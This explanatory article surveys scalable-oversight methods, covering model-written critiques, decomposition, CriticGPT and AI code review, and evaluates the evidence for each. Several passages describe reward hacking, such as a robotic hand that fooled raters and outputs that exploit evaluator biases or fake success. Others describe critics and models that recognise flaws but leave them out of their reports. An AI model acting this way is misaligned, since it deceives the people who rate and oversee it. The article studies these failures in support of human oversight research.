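# Critiques or subtasks: two ways of helping people evaluate AI outputs they cannot judge alone

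## What problem do critiques and decomposition solve, and how do they differ?

Critique-assisted evaluation and decomposition-based oversight are two methods for helping a person judge AI output that is too long or difficult to judge alone. In critique-assisted evaluation, a model writes comments pointing to possible flaws, and the person uses them to judge the whole output. In decomposition-based oversight, people judge the output one small part at a time, or answer smaller questions about its quality, and a rule combines their answers into a verdict on the whole. Researchers class both methods as scalable oversight, the search for ways to keep human supervision reliable as AI outputs become harder to judge. Such methods are needed mostly because developers rely on people's ratings to train language models.

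### How training on human ratings goes wrong

A language model first learns to predict text. That alone does not make it a useful assistant, so developers train it further on people's opinions of its outputs, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the technique into three steps. First, people rate samples of the model's output, often by picking the better of two answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on these ratings to predict how a person would rate new outputs. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its outputs score well with the reward model, typically with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

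The last step looks for the model that maximises the average of r̂(x), the reward model's score for an output x. That score estimates how the evaluators, the people who judge the outputs, would rate x, so the actual quality of x affects the calculation only through their judgment. Suppose a model writes programs, and the evaluators try each program on a couple of ordinary inputs before they rate it. A program that fails only on unusual inputs gets the same rating as a correct one, so training doesn't discourage the fault. If the faulty program comes with a more confident explanation, it may get a higher rating, and training then favours it.

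Whether more ratings help depends largely on whether evaluators miss flaws at random. If each evaluator independently overlooks a given flaw half the time, faulty programs still score lower on average, and more ratings make the difference clearer. But if nearly all evaluators overlook the same kind of flaw, more ratings only train the reward model to overlook it more reliably. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warned that such systematic misses might lead a model to learn answers that look good to the evaluator but contain flaws that exploit human biases. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using ratings from people who saw only flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, because the raters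 could not tell the difference.

Better working conditions can reduce some evaluation mistakes. Casper and colleagues class mistakes caused by haste or inattention as tractable. They class it as a fundamental problem that people can give poor ratings on hard tasks even with perfect information and extended time. Such an evaluator is weak relative to the task, however capable in other respects. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) lists finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper as examples of work that people will struggle to evaluate.

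Waiting to see how things turn out seldom solves the problem. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of designing a public transit system, where each new piece of evidence about long-term results would take ten years to arrive. Developers who cannot wait tend to train on a quick measure that usually correlates with what they want, such as reported user satisfaction. But a model that maximises reported satisfaction may do so by creating a false appearance of success, so the developers still cannot tell whether its outputs are good.

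Three 2018 papers proposed that AI systems should help people judge AI outputs. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two models argue against each other before a human judge. Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification, in which a person answers hard questions by putting subquestions to copies of a model, and the model then learns to match the person's answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which developers train assistants to help people evaluate outputs, then use those assistants to help evaluate the next, harder task.

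As Saunders and colleagues point out, assisted evaluation depends on the assistance being easier to judge than the base task, which is the task whose output people are evaluating. Critiques and decomposition provide different kinds of assistance. By 2022, OpenAI was working on both, giving chapter summaries to people judging the summary of a whole book (decomposition) and critical comments to people judging a model's answers to questions about a text (critiques).

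### One program, judged in two ways

Suppose an AI system has written a short program with three functions, and someone must decide whether it is fit to use. The first function reads a day's temperatures from a file, the second calculates their average, and the third sends a frost warning if the average is below zero.

In critique-assisted evaluation, one person gets the whole program and a comment from a critic, a model trained or prompted to write critiques. The comment is that the second function divides by the number of readings, so it crashes when the file is empty. The evaluator looks at that line, decides whether the comment is right and how much it matters, and then rates the whole program.

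In decomposition-based oversight, three people each get only one of the program's three functions, with a sentence on what it should do, and judge that function alone. One person could equally judge all three on separate occasions. The program passes only if all three functions pass.

Critiques and decomposition place the burden of evaluation on different people. A critique directs the evaluator's attention, but the evaluator must still understand the program well enough to rate it, even if it is a hundred thousand lines long, and is still responsible for any fault the critic did not mention. Decomposition shifts this burden from each evaluator to whoever divides the program into parts and writes the rule for combining the verdicts. It also assigns someone to look at every part, including those where nobody suspects a fault, whereas a critic picks out a few places and leaves the evaluator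 to check the rest.

### What each method takes for granted

Critiques help only if confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it. One of the tasks Saunders and colleagues used is a logic puzzle where this is clearly true. The solver must set several true-or-false variables so that every condition on a list is true, and each condition involves three of the variables. Someone checking a proposed answer without help may have to go through the whole list. A critique identifies one condition that the answer breaks, so the checker only has to look up three values.

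The assumption extends one that Leike and colleagues had made about training on ratings in general, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They noted an exception for yes-or-no questions, where anyone can produce an answer and judging it may be as hard as working it out. They argued that asking for an explanation along with the answer makes judging the easier task again. Critiques take this further, because finding what is wrong with a program is often easier than writing it, and confirming a fault that somebody has already found should be easier still.

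Judging a critique is not always easy, though. Saunders and colleagues noted that a question about how to solve climate change may lead to complex economic questions, which may in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change. They also warned that a misleading critique of a good output may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one. The evaluator therefore has to be able to reject false alarms as well as confirm real flaws. For example, an evaluator who programs very little might well believe a plausible but wrong comment that the averaging function fails on negative temperatures, and count it against the program. Critiques also cannot show that an output is sound, however many the evaluator checks, although one confirmed flaw is enough to show that it is faulty.

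Decomposition works only if the task can be split into parts that a person can judge, and if parts that are sound separately make a sound whole.

*Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a talk from Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on dividing up reasoning among people, illustrates decomposition with the choice between glasses and laser eye surgery. Someone without medical training cannot tell whether to trust the expert who recommends surgery or the expert who advises against it. But they can read ten Reddit posts and tell which of two lists better reflects the factors the posts discuss. Answers to small questions like this help them judge which factors matter, which in turn helps them compare the two options on those factors, until they can choose between the experts.

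Christiano and colleagues hoped that decomposition would also work on material too large for anyone to read. A person who hasn't read a hundred-page design document may still be able to divide a question about it into pieces that depend on smaller and smaller parts of the text. For training, they required only that the division lead to a somewhat better answer than one copy of the model gives by itself, even if the process is clumsy and slow.

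It is harder to tell whether correct parts make a correct whole. Suppose the first function in the frost program returns temperatures in Fahrenheit, and the third compares the average with zero, the freezing point in Celsius. If the descriptions do not mention units, all three functions can match their descriptions and pass, yet the program fails to warn of most frosts. The crash on an empty file is a local flaw, visible within a single part. The mismatch of units is a cross-part flaw, which people can find only by comparing two or more parts or noticing that something is missing from the whole. Whoever splits the task can add a check that the units agree, but only if they think of units.

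Leike and colleagues therefore required the subtasks to cover every aspect of the output. They warned that if one were left out, the model in training might optimise it in an arbitrary and undesirable direction. This resembles the original problem of missed flaws, except that the evaluation plan omits something rather than a person failing to notice it.

Combining the verdicts is also difficult. Requiring every part to pass suits a program, but small chances of error add up. If each of twenty verdicts independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is only about 36%. In other cases, no mechanical rule works. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person comparing two transit system designs, who might ask separately about usefulness, cost and possible risks. Somebody then has to decide how much extra cost a gain in usefulness is worth. The subquestions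 don't settle that, and two careful people could reach opposite recommendations from the same answers.

### Dividing the work, the output or the evaluation

"Decomposition" causes some confusion because people use it to mean dividing the work of a task, dividing a finished output, or dividing the evaluation.

When people divide the work of producing an answer, each person or model makes a piece and someone assembles the pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) calls this factored generation. In its example, a participant who has to list all the nouns in a sentence can give easier tasks to others and build the list from their results. Amplification, as Christiano and colleagues first set it up, also works this way, since the person and the copies of the model construct the answer together.

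Dividing the evaluation, which Ought calls factored evaluation, keeps the answer whole and splits the question of whether it is good into smaller ones. In this version of the noun exercise, the participant chooses the better of two proposed answers. Ought moved its experiments from generation to evaluation in 2019, partly for reasons of principle. If experts or models can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding those answers piece by piece. Checking is also often easier than doing; a completed Sudoku, for example, is easier to check than to solve. Finally, training needs a score. Factored generation yields only an example of the desired behaviour, and if a model cannot copy the example exactly, its developers still need to measure how far short it falls. Factored evaluation provides that measure directly, so it can replace the unaided human rating.

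One way to divide an evaluation is to divide the finished output, such as by splitting the frost program into functions or an essay into claims. Ought listed a strategy like this called Claim Validation, in which the judge splits each answer into distinct claims and asks the experts for evidence on each. But an evaluation can also be divided without dividing the output. Leike and colleagues imagined an assistant that would help a user judge a fantasy novel by summarising the plot, checking spelling and grammar, summarising the development of the characters and assessing the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs covers the whole book. If a character dies in chapter three and reappears without explanation in chapter thirty, people who each read one chapter will not notice, but a summary of the characters' development may well reveal it. How the evaluator divides the work therefore affects which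 flaws are local and which are cross-part.

Recursive reward modelling divides only the evaluation into subtasks. A model being trained to write a novel writes the whole novel itself, and assistants then help the user judge it. The assistants can answer subquestions, but they can also offer critiques. For example, an assistant could suggest the most serious weakness it can find in the novel and leave the user to decide whether the weakness is real and how much it matters.

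## How do model-written critiques help people find flaws, and by how much?

A critique helps an evaluator if it points to a real flaw that the evaluator would otherwise have missed. Saunders and colleagues measured how often this happened when people judged summaries, and McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of computer programs. Both studies came from OpenAI and used models that are now several generations old, so their percentages are a poor guide to what a critic can find today. The experiments are still worth following in detail because the researchers knew where some of the flaws were, whereas companies reporting on their own AI reviewers usually don't.

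### A model that answers, critiques and judges critiques

The base task in the 2022 experiment was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a short story. Contractors wrote examples of this task and several related ones, and Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to imitate them. The model learned to write summaries, judge whether a summary had flaws, write critiques describing flaws, and judge whether a critique was valid and helpful. In one example, a story about a quiet king ends by revealing that he is Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention the video game.

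The team collected these examples in rounds, because each task needed material from the one before. Contractors first wrote summaries, and a model trained on those produced new summaries for them to critique. A model trained on their critiques then wrote its own, which contractors marked as helpful or unhelpful.

The researchers trained one model on all the tasks, so the critic was as capable as the model it criticised. They expected it to recognise, when critiquing, any mistake it could recognise when writing. However, it could not always put what it recognised into words, a shortfall they called the discriminator-critique gap. The model also learned to judge critiques, so it could score each one for helpfulness, and the researchers could show evaluators the highest-scoring critiques first.

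### Six evaluators for each question

For each question about a text, Saunders and colleagues prepared three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote an honest one and then a misleading one with a flaw that would be hard to spot. Six other contractors, two per summary, each listed as many flaws as they could find. One contractor in each pair also saw critiques from the model.

The assisted evaluators saw eight critiques, minus any duplicates, and their helpfulness scores. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it, though they edited only 15.3% of those they used. No evaluator had a time limit, and they were told to spend long enough to find every flaw at least 90% of the time.

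An evaluator who is shown eight suggested critiques may simply accept more of them, including bad ones, so the researchers needed known flaws to tell whether longer lists were better. The misleading summaries provided these, because each contained a planted flaw, an error that a contractor had inserted deliberately. The same contractor checked whether the evaluators had found it and judged whether their other critiques were valid.

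| Measure | Kind of summary | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | Misleading | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | Misleading | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | Misleading | 73% | 71% |
| Summaries in which evaluators found fault | Model-written | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating out of 7 | Model-written | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Evaluators with critiques found the planted flaw about two-thirds more often, but still missed it more than half the time. Each detection rate has a standard error of five percentage points, so there is fairly clear evidence of an improvement, though its exact size is uncertain.

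The nearly constant share of valid critiques suggests that the help did not make evaluators much less discriminating. But they wrote more critiques with help, so they also made more mistakes. The number of valid critiques and the valid share together imply roughly 0.2 invalid critiques per summary without help and 0.4 with it. Whether the extra valid critiques justify the extra invalid ones depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

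The results for model-written summaries are harder to interpret, because nobody knew in advance what was wrong with them. With critiques, evaluators found fault more often and gave lower ratings, which could mean that the critiques revealed real flaws or just that they made evaluators fussier. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that some critiques found with assistance were fairly unimportant. The largest increases were in minor flaws and in complaints that a summary had left something out, while reports of major and critical flaws rose less.

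Evaluators listed more flaws when they saw more critiques. In an earlier trial, they listed an average of 0.74 flaws without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in every case. Highlighting the passages that supported each critique saved them a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Simply highlighting the longest strings of words that a critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

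The task was not especially hard for these evaluators. They could have read the whole text, and the job took up to about ten minutes, so with more patience they would probably have found many of the flaws they missed. The critic had also learned from critiques by the same pool of contractors. Saunders and colleagues described this as using the model to make their contractors more careful, which is a more modest achievement than helping people judge work they could not judge alone. They warned that the results might not carry over to harder tasks.

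### Does finding more flaws lead to better choices?

Saunders and colleagues originally wanted to show that critiques help people pick the better of two answers. They switched to the task of listing flaws only after the comparison experiments proved difficult.

Evaluators compared answers faster with critiques. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five unassisted people about which answer was better. Human-written critiques brought a single evaluator significantly closer to that standard, while model-written critiques produced a small improvement that could have been due to chance. The team stopped there because getting a clear result would have taken far more labelling.

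This is weak evidence against model-written critiques, since the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Agreement with five unassisted people was also a poor standard, because an assisted evaluator who noticed a flaw that all five missed, and chose the other answer, would be counted as wrong. Such a standard can show that help reduces careless mistakes, but not that it exposes flaws people systematically miss.

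### How CriticGPT learned to find bugs

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code. It quoted passages from a program and commented on each. The 2022 critic had learned by imitating human critiques, but CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of its critiques, so it did not need a human example of every good comment.

In the first step of training, contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. To keep the bugs hard to find, they checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this.

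The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor gave each critique an overall rating and also rated whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained trivial complaints or false alarms, which McAleese and colleagues call hallucinated bugs.

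Contractors agreed more about which of two critiques was better when they had a known, planted bug to look for. Without one, they often disagreed, and a contractor may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is correct or whether the critique has missed something important. Critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse in the researchers' automated tests.

The team trained a reward model on the overall ratings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic, as developers do for models that give ordinary answers. So the critic could, in principle, also learn to exploit its raters' mistakes.

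A final step runs each time someone asks for a critique. A critic that writes freely may stop after one or two comments, so the researchers forced it to continue by inserting the marker that opens a quotation, which made it select a passage and comment on it. The critic first writes four versions of a comment, and the reward model picks the best two. The critic then extends each of those in four ways, and the reward model again keeps the best two. This round of extension and selection happens three times, for a total of 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28 candidate critiques.

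To choose among the 28, the procedure takes the candidate with the highest value of

reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 2.0 and another with four comments scores 1.7. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique scores higher, 2.2 to 2.1. With a bonus of 0.2, the longer one scores higher, 2.5 to 2.4. Users can therefore get longer critiques by raising the bonus, without retraining the critic. Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms. The standard setting gave about four comments per program.

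### What CriticGPT and its human partners found

McAleese and colleagues compared the critic with contractors from the group that helped train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in the tests, and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. The critic found substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred model-written critiques of that code to human ones more than 80% of the time. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time.

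The difference between 80% and 63% partly reflects how the researchers chose the programs. The critic had trained mostly on planted bugs, and it learned not to report some kinds of error that were rare among them. The planted bugs were also more severe and harder for people to find. The natural errors came from programs in which a contractor had already noticed a clear problem, so the test excluded errors that contractors had overlooked, which favours the human reviewers. An unselected sample of ordinary ChatGPT code might well have given a different result.

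The 63% figure is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the critic's critique to a human reviewer's, with ties counting as half, not the share of errors the critic found. The human reviewers lost largely because they made fewer comments, and some did not know the programming libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues thought that better reviewers surely existed, but these were the sort of people whose ratings were being used to train ChatGPT.

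In another condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments but less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's alone, with fewer trivial complaints and false alarms. Compared with critiques by unaided contractors, they were much more comprehensive but had more false alarms.

Raters preferred the human-critic teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors 60.4% of the time, and preferred the critic's own critiques to the contractors' 62.8% of the time. That difference is well within the uncertainty, so the preference ratings alone do not show that the teams beat the critic. The argument for the teams is that they offered a better tradeoff between coverage and false alarms than the researchers could get by adjusting the critic's length bonus.

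### Problems in "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT, without the search step, on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of supposedly flawless answers.

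The two percentages refer to different sets of answers, so they do not show that critiques quadrupled the number of problems found. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers supposedly flawless answers in general. Suppose the critic flags 250 out of a thousand such answers. If reviewers confirm a serious problem in 24% of those, they have found 60 problems, or 6% of the thousand, no more than an unaided second rater would report. If the critic flags 800, the same rate yields 192 problems, a large improvement. McAleese and colleagues do not give the share that the critic flagged.

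The reviewers' tasks also differed. One group judged whether a specific complaint was right, while the other had to find any problem themselves. A fairer test would give unaided raters the same flagged answers. Even so, the result shows that the critic could direct people to serious problems in answers that had already passed a human check, and could do so outside the programming tasks it was trained on.

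As in 2022, the benefit largely disappeared when evaluators had to choose between two outputs. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming-competition problems. In each pair, one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct program and could not run the code. Critiques of both programs did not help them significantly. The researchers suspected that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had generated many programs to find convincing pairs but only one critique per program. They also used an early critic without the search step.

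Assisted ratings are meant to produce better models, but neither team trained a new model on them to check whether they do. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, but noted that a critic might introduce consistent biases.

### AI reviewers at work

People miss many flaws without help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes without any visible failure. Participants who missed these mistakes were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others had evidence of the defect but misread it.

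Model-written critiques are now probably used most in code review, where somebody checks a developer's proposed change to a shared program (a "pull request") before it goes in. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max models. They write that CriticGPT, which saw only one short piece of code, was not suitable for deployment. The newer reviewer can look through the entire codebase and run programs. In their tests, an ordinary GPT-5 model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities, and training for code review improved the results further.

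OpenAI runs the reviewer on all its own pull requests, and by October 2025 the reviewer was also handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The rate was 46% for comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding system, and 53% for comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues interpret the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer has not become much worse at checking work by the same underlying model.

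The 52.7% rate gives some indication of how many comments developers thought worth acting on, but it does not measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Developers often used Codex to make the changes, so their response to a comment was not always an independent human judgement. OpenAI also reports fewer cases in which accepted code later needed a bug fix, but it gives no figure or comparison group, and other changes at the company could have contributed.

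Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a more expensive approach. Several AI agents look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about twenty minutes and typically costs $15 to $25. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the system. In one case, a single-line change that looked routine would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone.

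Anthropic also reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. This figure is not comparable to OpenAI's 52.7% because the two companies treat ignored comments differently. If a developer reads a comment and does nothing about it, OpenAI counts it as unsuccessful, while Anthropic counts it among the findings not marked incorrect.

It can be hard to decide what counts as a false alarm, even with a known answer. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models rejected 27 code fixes that the test classed as correct. On inspection, 24 of the rejections described a real defect, usually one that the official fix shared. The models also accepted faulty fixes. One model accepted 28 in one setting but named the defect in 16 of those reviews, so a person would have learned more from its comments than from its verdicts alone.

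### Do reviewers find more of what matters?

The company reports have no group of reviewers working without AI, but an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) does. In it, 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, carried out 72 reviews of small programs containing 48 planted issues in total. They did some reviews alone and started others from a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4. For the rest, the researchers gave them a review that identified every planted issue and told them an AI system had written it.

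Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found more low-severity issues than those working alone, but no more high-severity ones. On average they kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments, and they tended to focus on the places it had pointed out, a habit related to over-reliance. They were no more confident in their reviews and saved no time.

Tufano and colleagues found no time saving with the complete review either. Developers still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. Confirming one flaw may well be easier than finding it, but a person with a long list of comments has many to confirm, while a person working alone can stop when they run out of ideas. The critiques came from a general-purpose model from 2024, and the programs were a few hundred lines at most, so a current model reviewing a large codebase might produce quite different results.

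Similar difficulties have come up with newer models in scientific peer review. The organisers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, gave authors and reviewers AI-written reviews alongside human ones. In the 5,834 survey responses analysed in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), people preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The AI reviews were weaker at judging which problems mattered most. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessing AI reviews of published papers said the reviews had found errors in code that a human reviewer would never have opened. But one scientist who thought a criticism was correct had not read enough of the code to be certain, and another used an AI system to check the claim.

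Critics may be most useful when they find flaws that people miss. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's comments with those of human reviewers on 179 pull requests. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that people had suggested, but about 40% of the many other issues it raised were meaningful. A reviewer would therefore find more improvements by using both sets of comments than by using either alone, but would have to discard most of ChatGPT's additions.

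*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a newer trial that gave human raters nine forms of assistance. It is mainly relevant to how much people trust such help. There are few public signs that assisted rating has been adopted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of leading AI companies using scalable oversight protocols in production. AI code review helps people supervise AI-written work, so it may be an exception, depending on how broadly one defines scalable oversight.

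Review for developers differs somewhat from the use that the 2022 and 2024 experiments were aimed at. Trębacz and colleagues treat it and checking during training as separate problems. A reviewer for developers has to avoid false alarms, or people will stop using it. During training, OpenAI relies on automated checks, which can be oversensitive because no person has to read each complaint. Neither company's account describes giving critiques to the people whose ratings train a model.

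## Which flaws do critiques leave undetected?

The evaluators in the 2022 summary experiment missed more than half of the planted flaws, even when they had eight critiques to read. A flaw can go undetected because the critic doesn't notice it, or notices it but doesn't mention it. The critic may also describe it too vaguely to convince anyone, or mention it in the middle of a list of trivial complaints.

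### Flaws the critic does not notice

Recent tests of AI code review give some idea of how much critics overlook. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight models on 100 pull requests that people had already commented on, and no model detected more than 31% of the issues those people had raised. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human reviewers' comments into automated tests and found that review tools identified about 40% of the issues. These figures don't exactly measure the share of bugs detected, because human reviewers also comment on project standards and maintainability, and the models may have found real problems that people missed. Newer models may also do better.

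Critics are more likely to miss a flaw when it closely resembles correct work. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could spot faulty legal citations. The models caught nearly all citations to the wrong case. They did much worse when a citation named the right case but pointed to the wrong place in it, catching between 36.5% and 60.6% of the hardest examples from court opinions. They often accepted a passage just because it was on the same topic as the claim.

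Critics do very well on some tasks. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for flaws planted in 24 statistical models that predict patient outcomes. It could only query the models and examine their predictions. In each of three runs, it found 23 flaws and missed the same one, which reversed the effect of a patient characteristic on the predicted risk of death. This was the smallest effect the researchers had reversed. A purpose-built script found all 24 flaws, so the task probably suits systematic search. Results also vary by subject. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects faulty solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and human experts still beat the best model on some of the tasks.

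There is less evidence about flaws that involve several parts of an output. McAleese and colleagues noted that real bugs can spread across many lines and be hard to locate or explain, and said they had not investigated such cases. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage, which is awkward for a flaw like the mismatch of Fahrenheit and Celsius in the frost program. The critic would have to quote one of the two functions, though neither is wrong by itself.

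A critic that reads the whole program at least has a chance to notice a mismatch between parts. Trębacz and colleagues found that reviewers who see only the changed lines often miss how a change interacts with the rest of the codebase, which is one reason OpenAI gave its newer reviewer access to all of it. They do not say how many flaws involving more than one part of the code the newer reviewer catches.

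### Flaws the critic notices but does not report

Saunders and colleagues wanted to know how much of what their model recognised as wrong appeared in its critiques. This is hard to measure because writing an answer, telling whether it is flawed and explaining the flaw are different tasks. They put all three on one scale by measuring how good an answer each one produces when there are two to choose from.

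The model writes two answers to the same question. To measure generation, the researchers take one at random. To measure discrimination, they take the answer that the model rates as less likely to contain flaws. To measure critique, they have the model critique each answer and a person judge whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is. They then take the answer with the less serious flaw.

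They can then calculate how often the chosen answer beats one picked at random from the two. Choosing at random scores 50%. Always choosing the better answer scores 75%, because half the time the random pick is the same answer, which counts as half a win, and otherwise the chosen answer wins (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75). If discrimination scored 65% and critique 60%, the discriminator-critique gap would be five percentage points.

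Discrimination did better than critique on summaries and on the logic puzzle with a list of conditions. Critique did better on adding six-digit numbers and on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short texts. The comparison favours critique, because a person (or, for the puzzles and sums, a program) checks each critique. The model can suggest a flaw it is unsure of, and the check will reject the suggestion if it is wrong. Discrimination has no such check. Critique can therefore score higher even when the model has not reported every flaw it recognised.

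A model that is better at telling good outputs from bad ones than at critiquing them is not necessarily leaving out specific flaws it has found. Saunders and colleagues suggested that a model might recognise a careless contractor's writing style and rate the summary poorly without having found a mistake in it. They expected the gap between the two abilities to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks, partly for this reason. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same size from their least capable model to their most capable one. Larger models were better at critiquing their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault, but this ability still lagged behind their ability to tell good summaries from bad ones.

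Jan Leike, a co-author of both OpenAI studies, took a more hopeful view in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He called the gap surprisingly small and wrote that OpenAI had since struggled to find a clean example of it, in toy tasks or in a set of programs made for the purpose. This suggested to him that models were quite good at saying what was wrong with their work, but it worried him that the gap did not shrink as models grew.

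McAleese and colleagues later trained models to tell whether a program contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the best discriminator was most confidently wrong, their critic models still caught the bug about 54% of the time. They concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract what a model knows. If so, a small gap between a model's discrimination and its critiques may just mean that the discriminator was poor.

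Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions flaws that the answer omits. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested models on questions with deliberate defects, such as a picture that contradicted the text. Across the five models whose reasoning the paper examined, the reasoning identified the defect 47% of the time on average, but the answer pointed it out only 28% of the time. When the reasoning did identify a defect, the answer omitted it 46% of the time on average, with rates from 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision.

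These models had already put the problem into words, so they could have reported it. Li and colleagues attribute the omission to a tendency to comply with the user's request. Nobody had asked the models to look for flaws, so a model asked to write a critique would presumably leave out less. Evaluators might still learn something by reading a critic's reasoning as well as its comments.

Unreported flaws also weaken training. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that a model may be able to write good answers without being able to explain why some other answers are worse. Evaluators who depend on its critiques may then rate the good and the worse answers equally.

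### Vague comments and trivial ones

Some randomly chosen critiques published by Saunders and colleagues show that a critic can mention a flaw without helping the evaluator much. One critique of a summary about a city's response to the coronavirus was "This is inaccurate and should be omitted". It didn't identify what was inaccurate, and the human rater marked it unhelpful. The rater accepted another critique, that the article did not say a Navy ship was moving people away from virus hotspots. Even if both critiques were about the same mistake, an evaluator who saw only the vague one would still have had to find it.

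The model wrote five distinct critiques of another summary, about a politician's views on human rights, and all five were about the spelling of "principles". It gave the best of these a helpfulness score of 0.73, close to the 0.78 it gave the comment about the Navy ship. The score does not measure how serious a flaw is, and the researchers suspected that it favoured nit-picking. Since evaluators in the main experiment saw the highest-scoring critiques first, a critique of a serious flaw could easily have appeared below one about a spelling mistake.

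CriticGPT had a similar problem. In one example, it reviewed a function meant to open files only inside a particular folder. It correctly warned that a folder with a similar name could defeat the function's check, but it also warned, in much the same tone, that opening files in read-only mode might create vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that it had overstated the issues other than the folder check. An experienced programmer would probably see which warning mattered, but a weak evaluator might not.

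This doesn't always happen. In the clinical study, the language model found the planted flaw in 69 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. It reported a median of four problems in those runs.

### Catching more flaws means more false alarms

A critic that reports everything it suspects misses fewer flaws but raises more false alarms, as CriticGPT did in its longer critiques. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found the same tradeoff in code review agents. Agents designed to find every hidden issue could produce so many spurious findings that the useful ones were hard to pick out. In the legal citation test, instructing the model to stick more closely to the cited page raised both its catch rate on hard examples and its false alarm rate. No model combined a high catch rate on those examples with few false alarms.

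OpenAI deliberately accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in its code reviewer to make the comments more reliable. Trębacz and colleagues describe the aim as making comments for which this quantity is as large as possible:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose it takes five minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another ten. If fixing a serious bug now would save an hour later, the comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. For a minor flaw, where fixing it now would save only ten minutes, the chance must exceed 75%. A critic that follows this rule leaves out many minor flaws that it rates as probably real, but reports serious ones even when it is quite uncertain.

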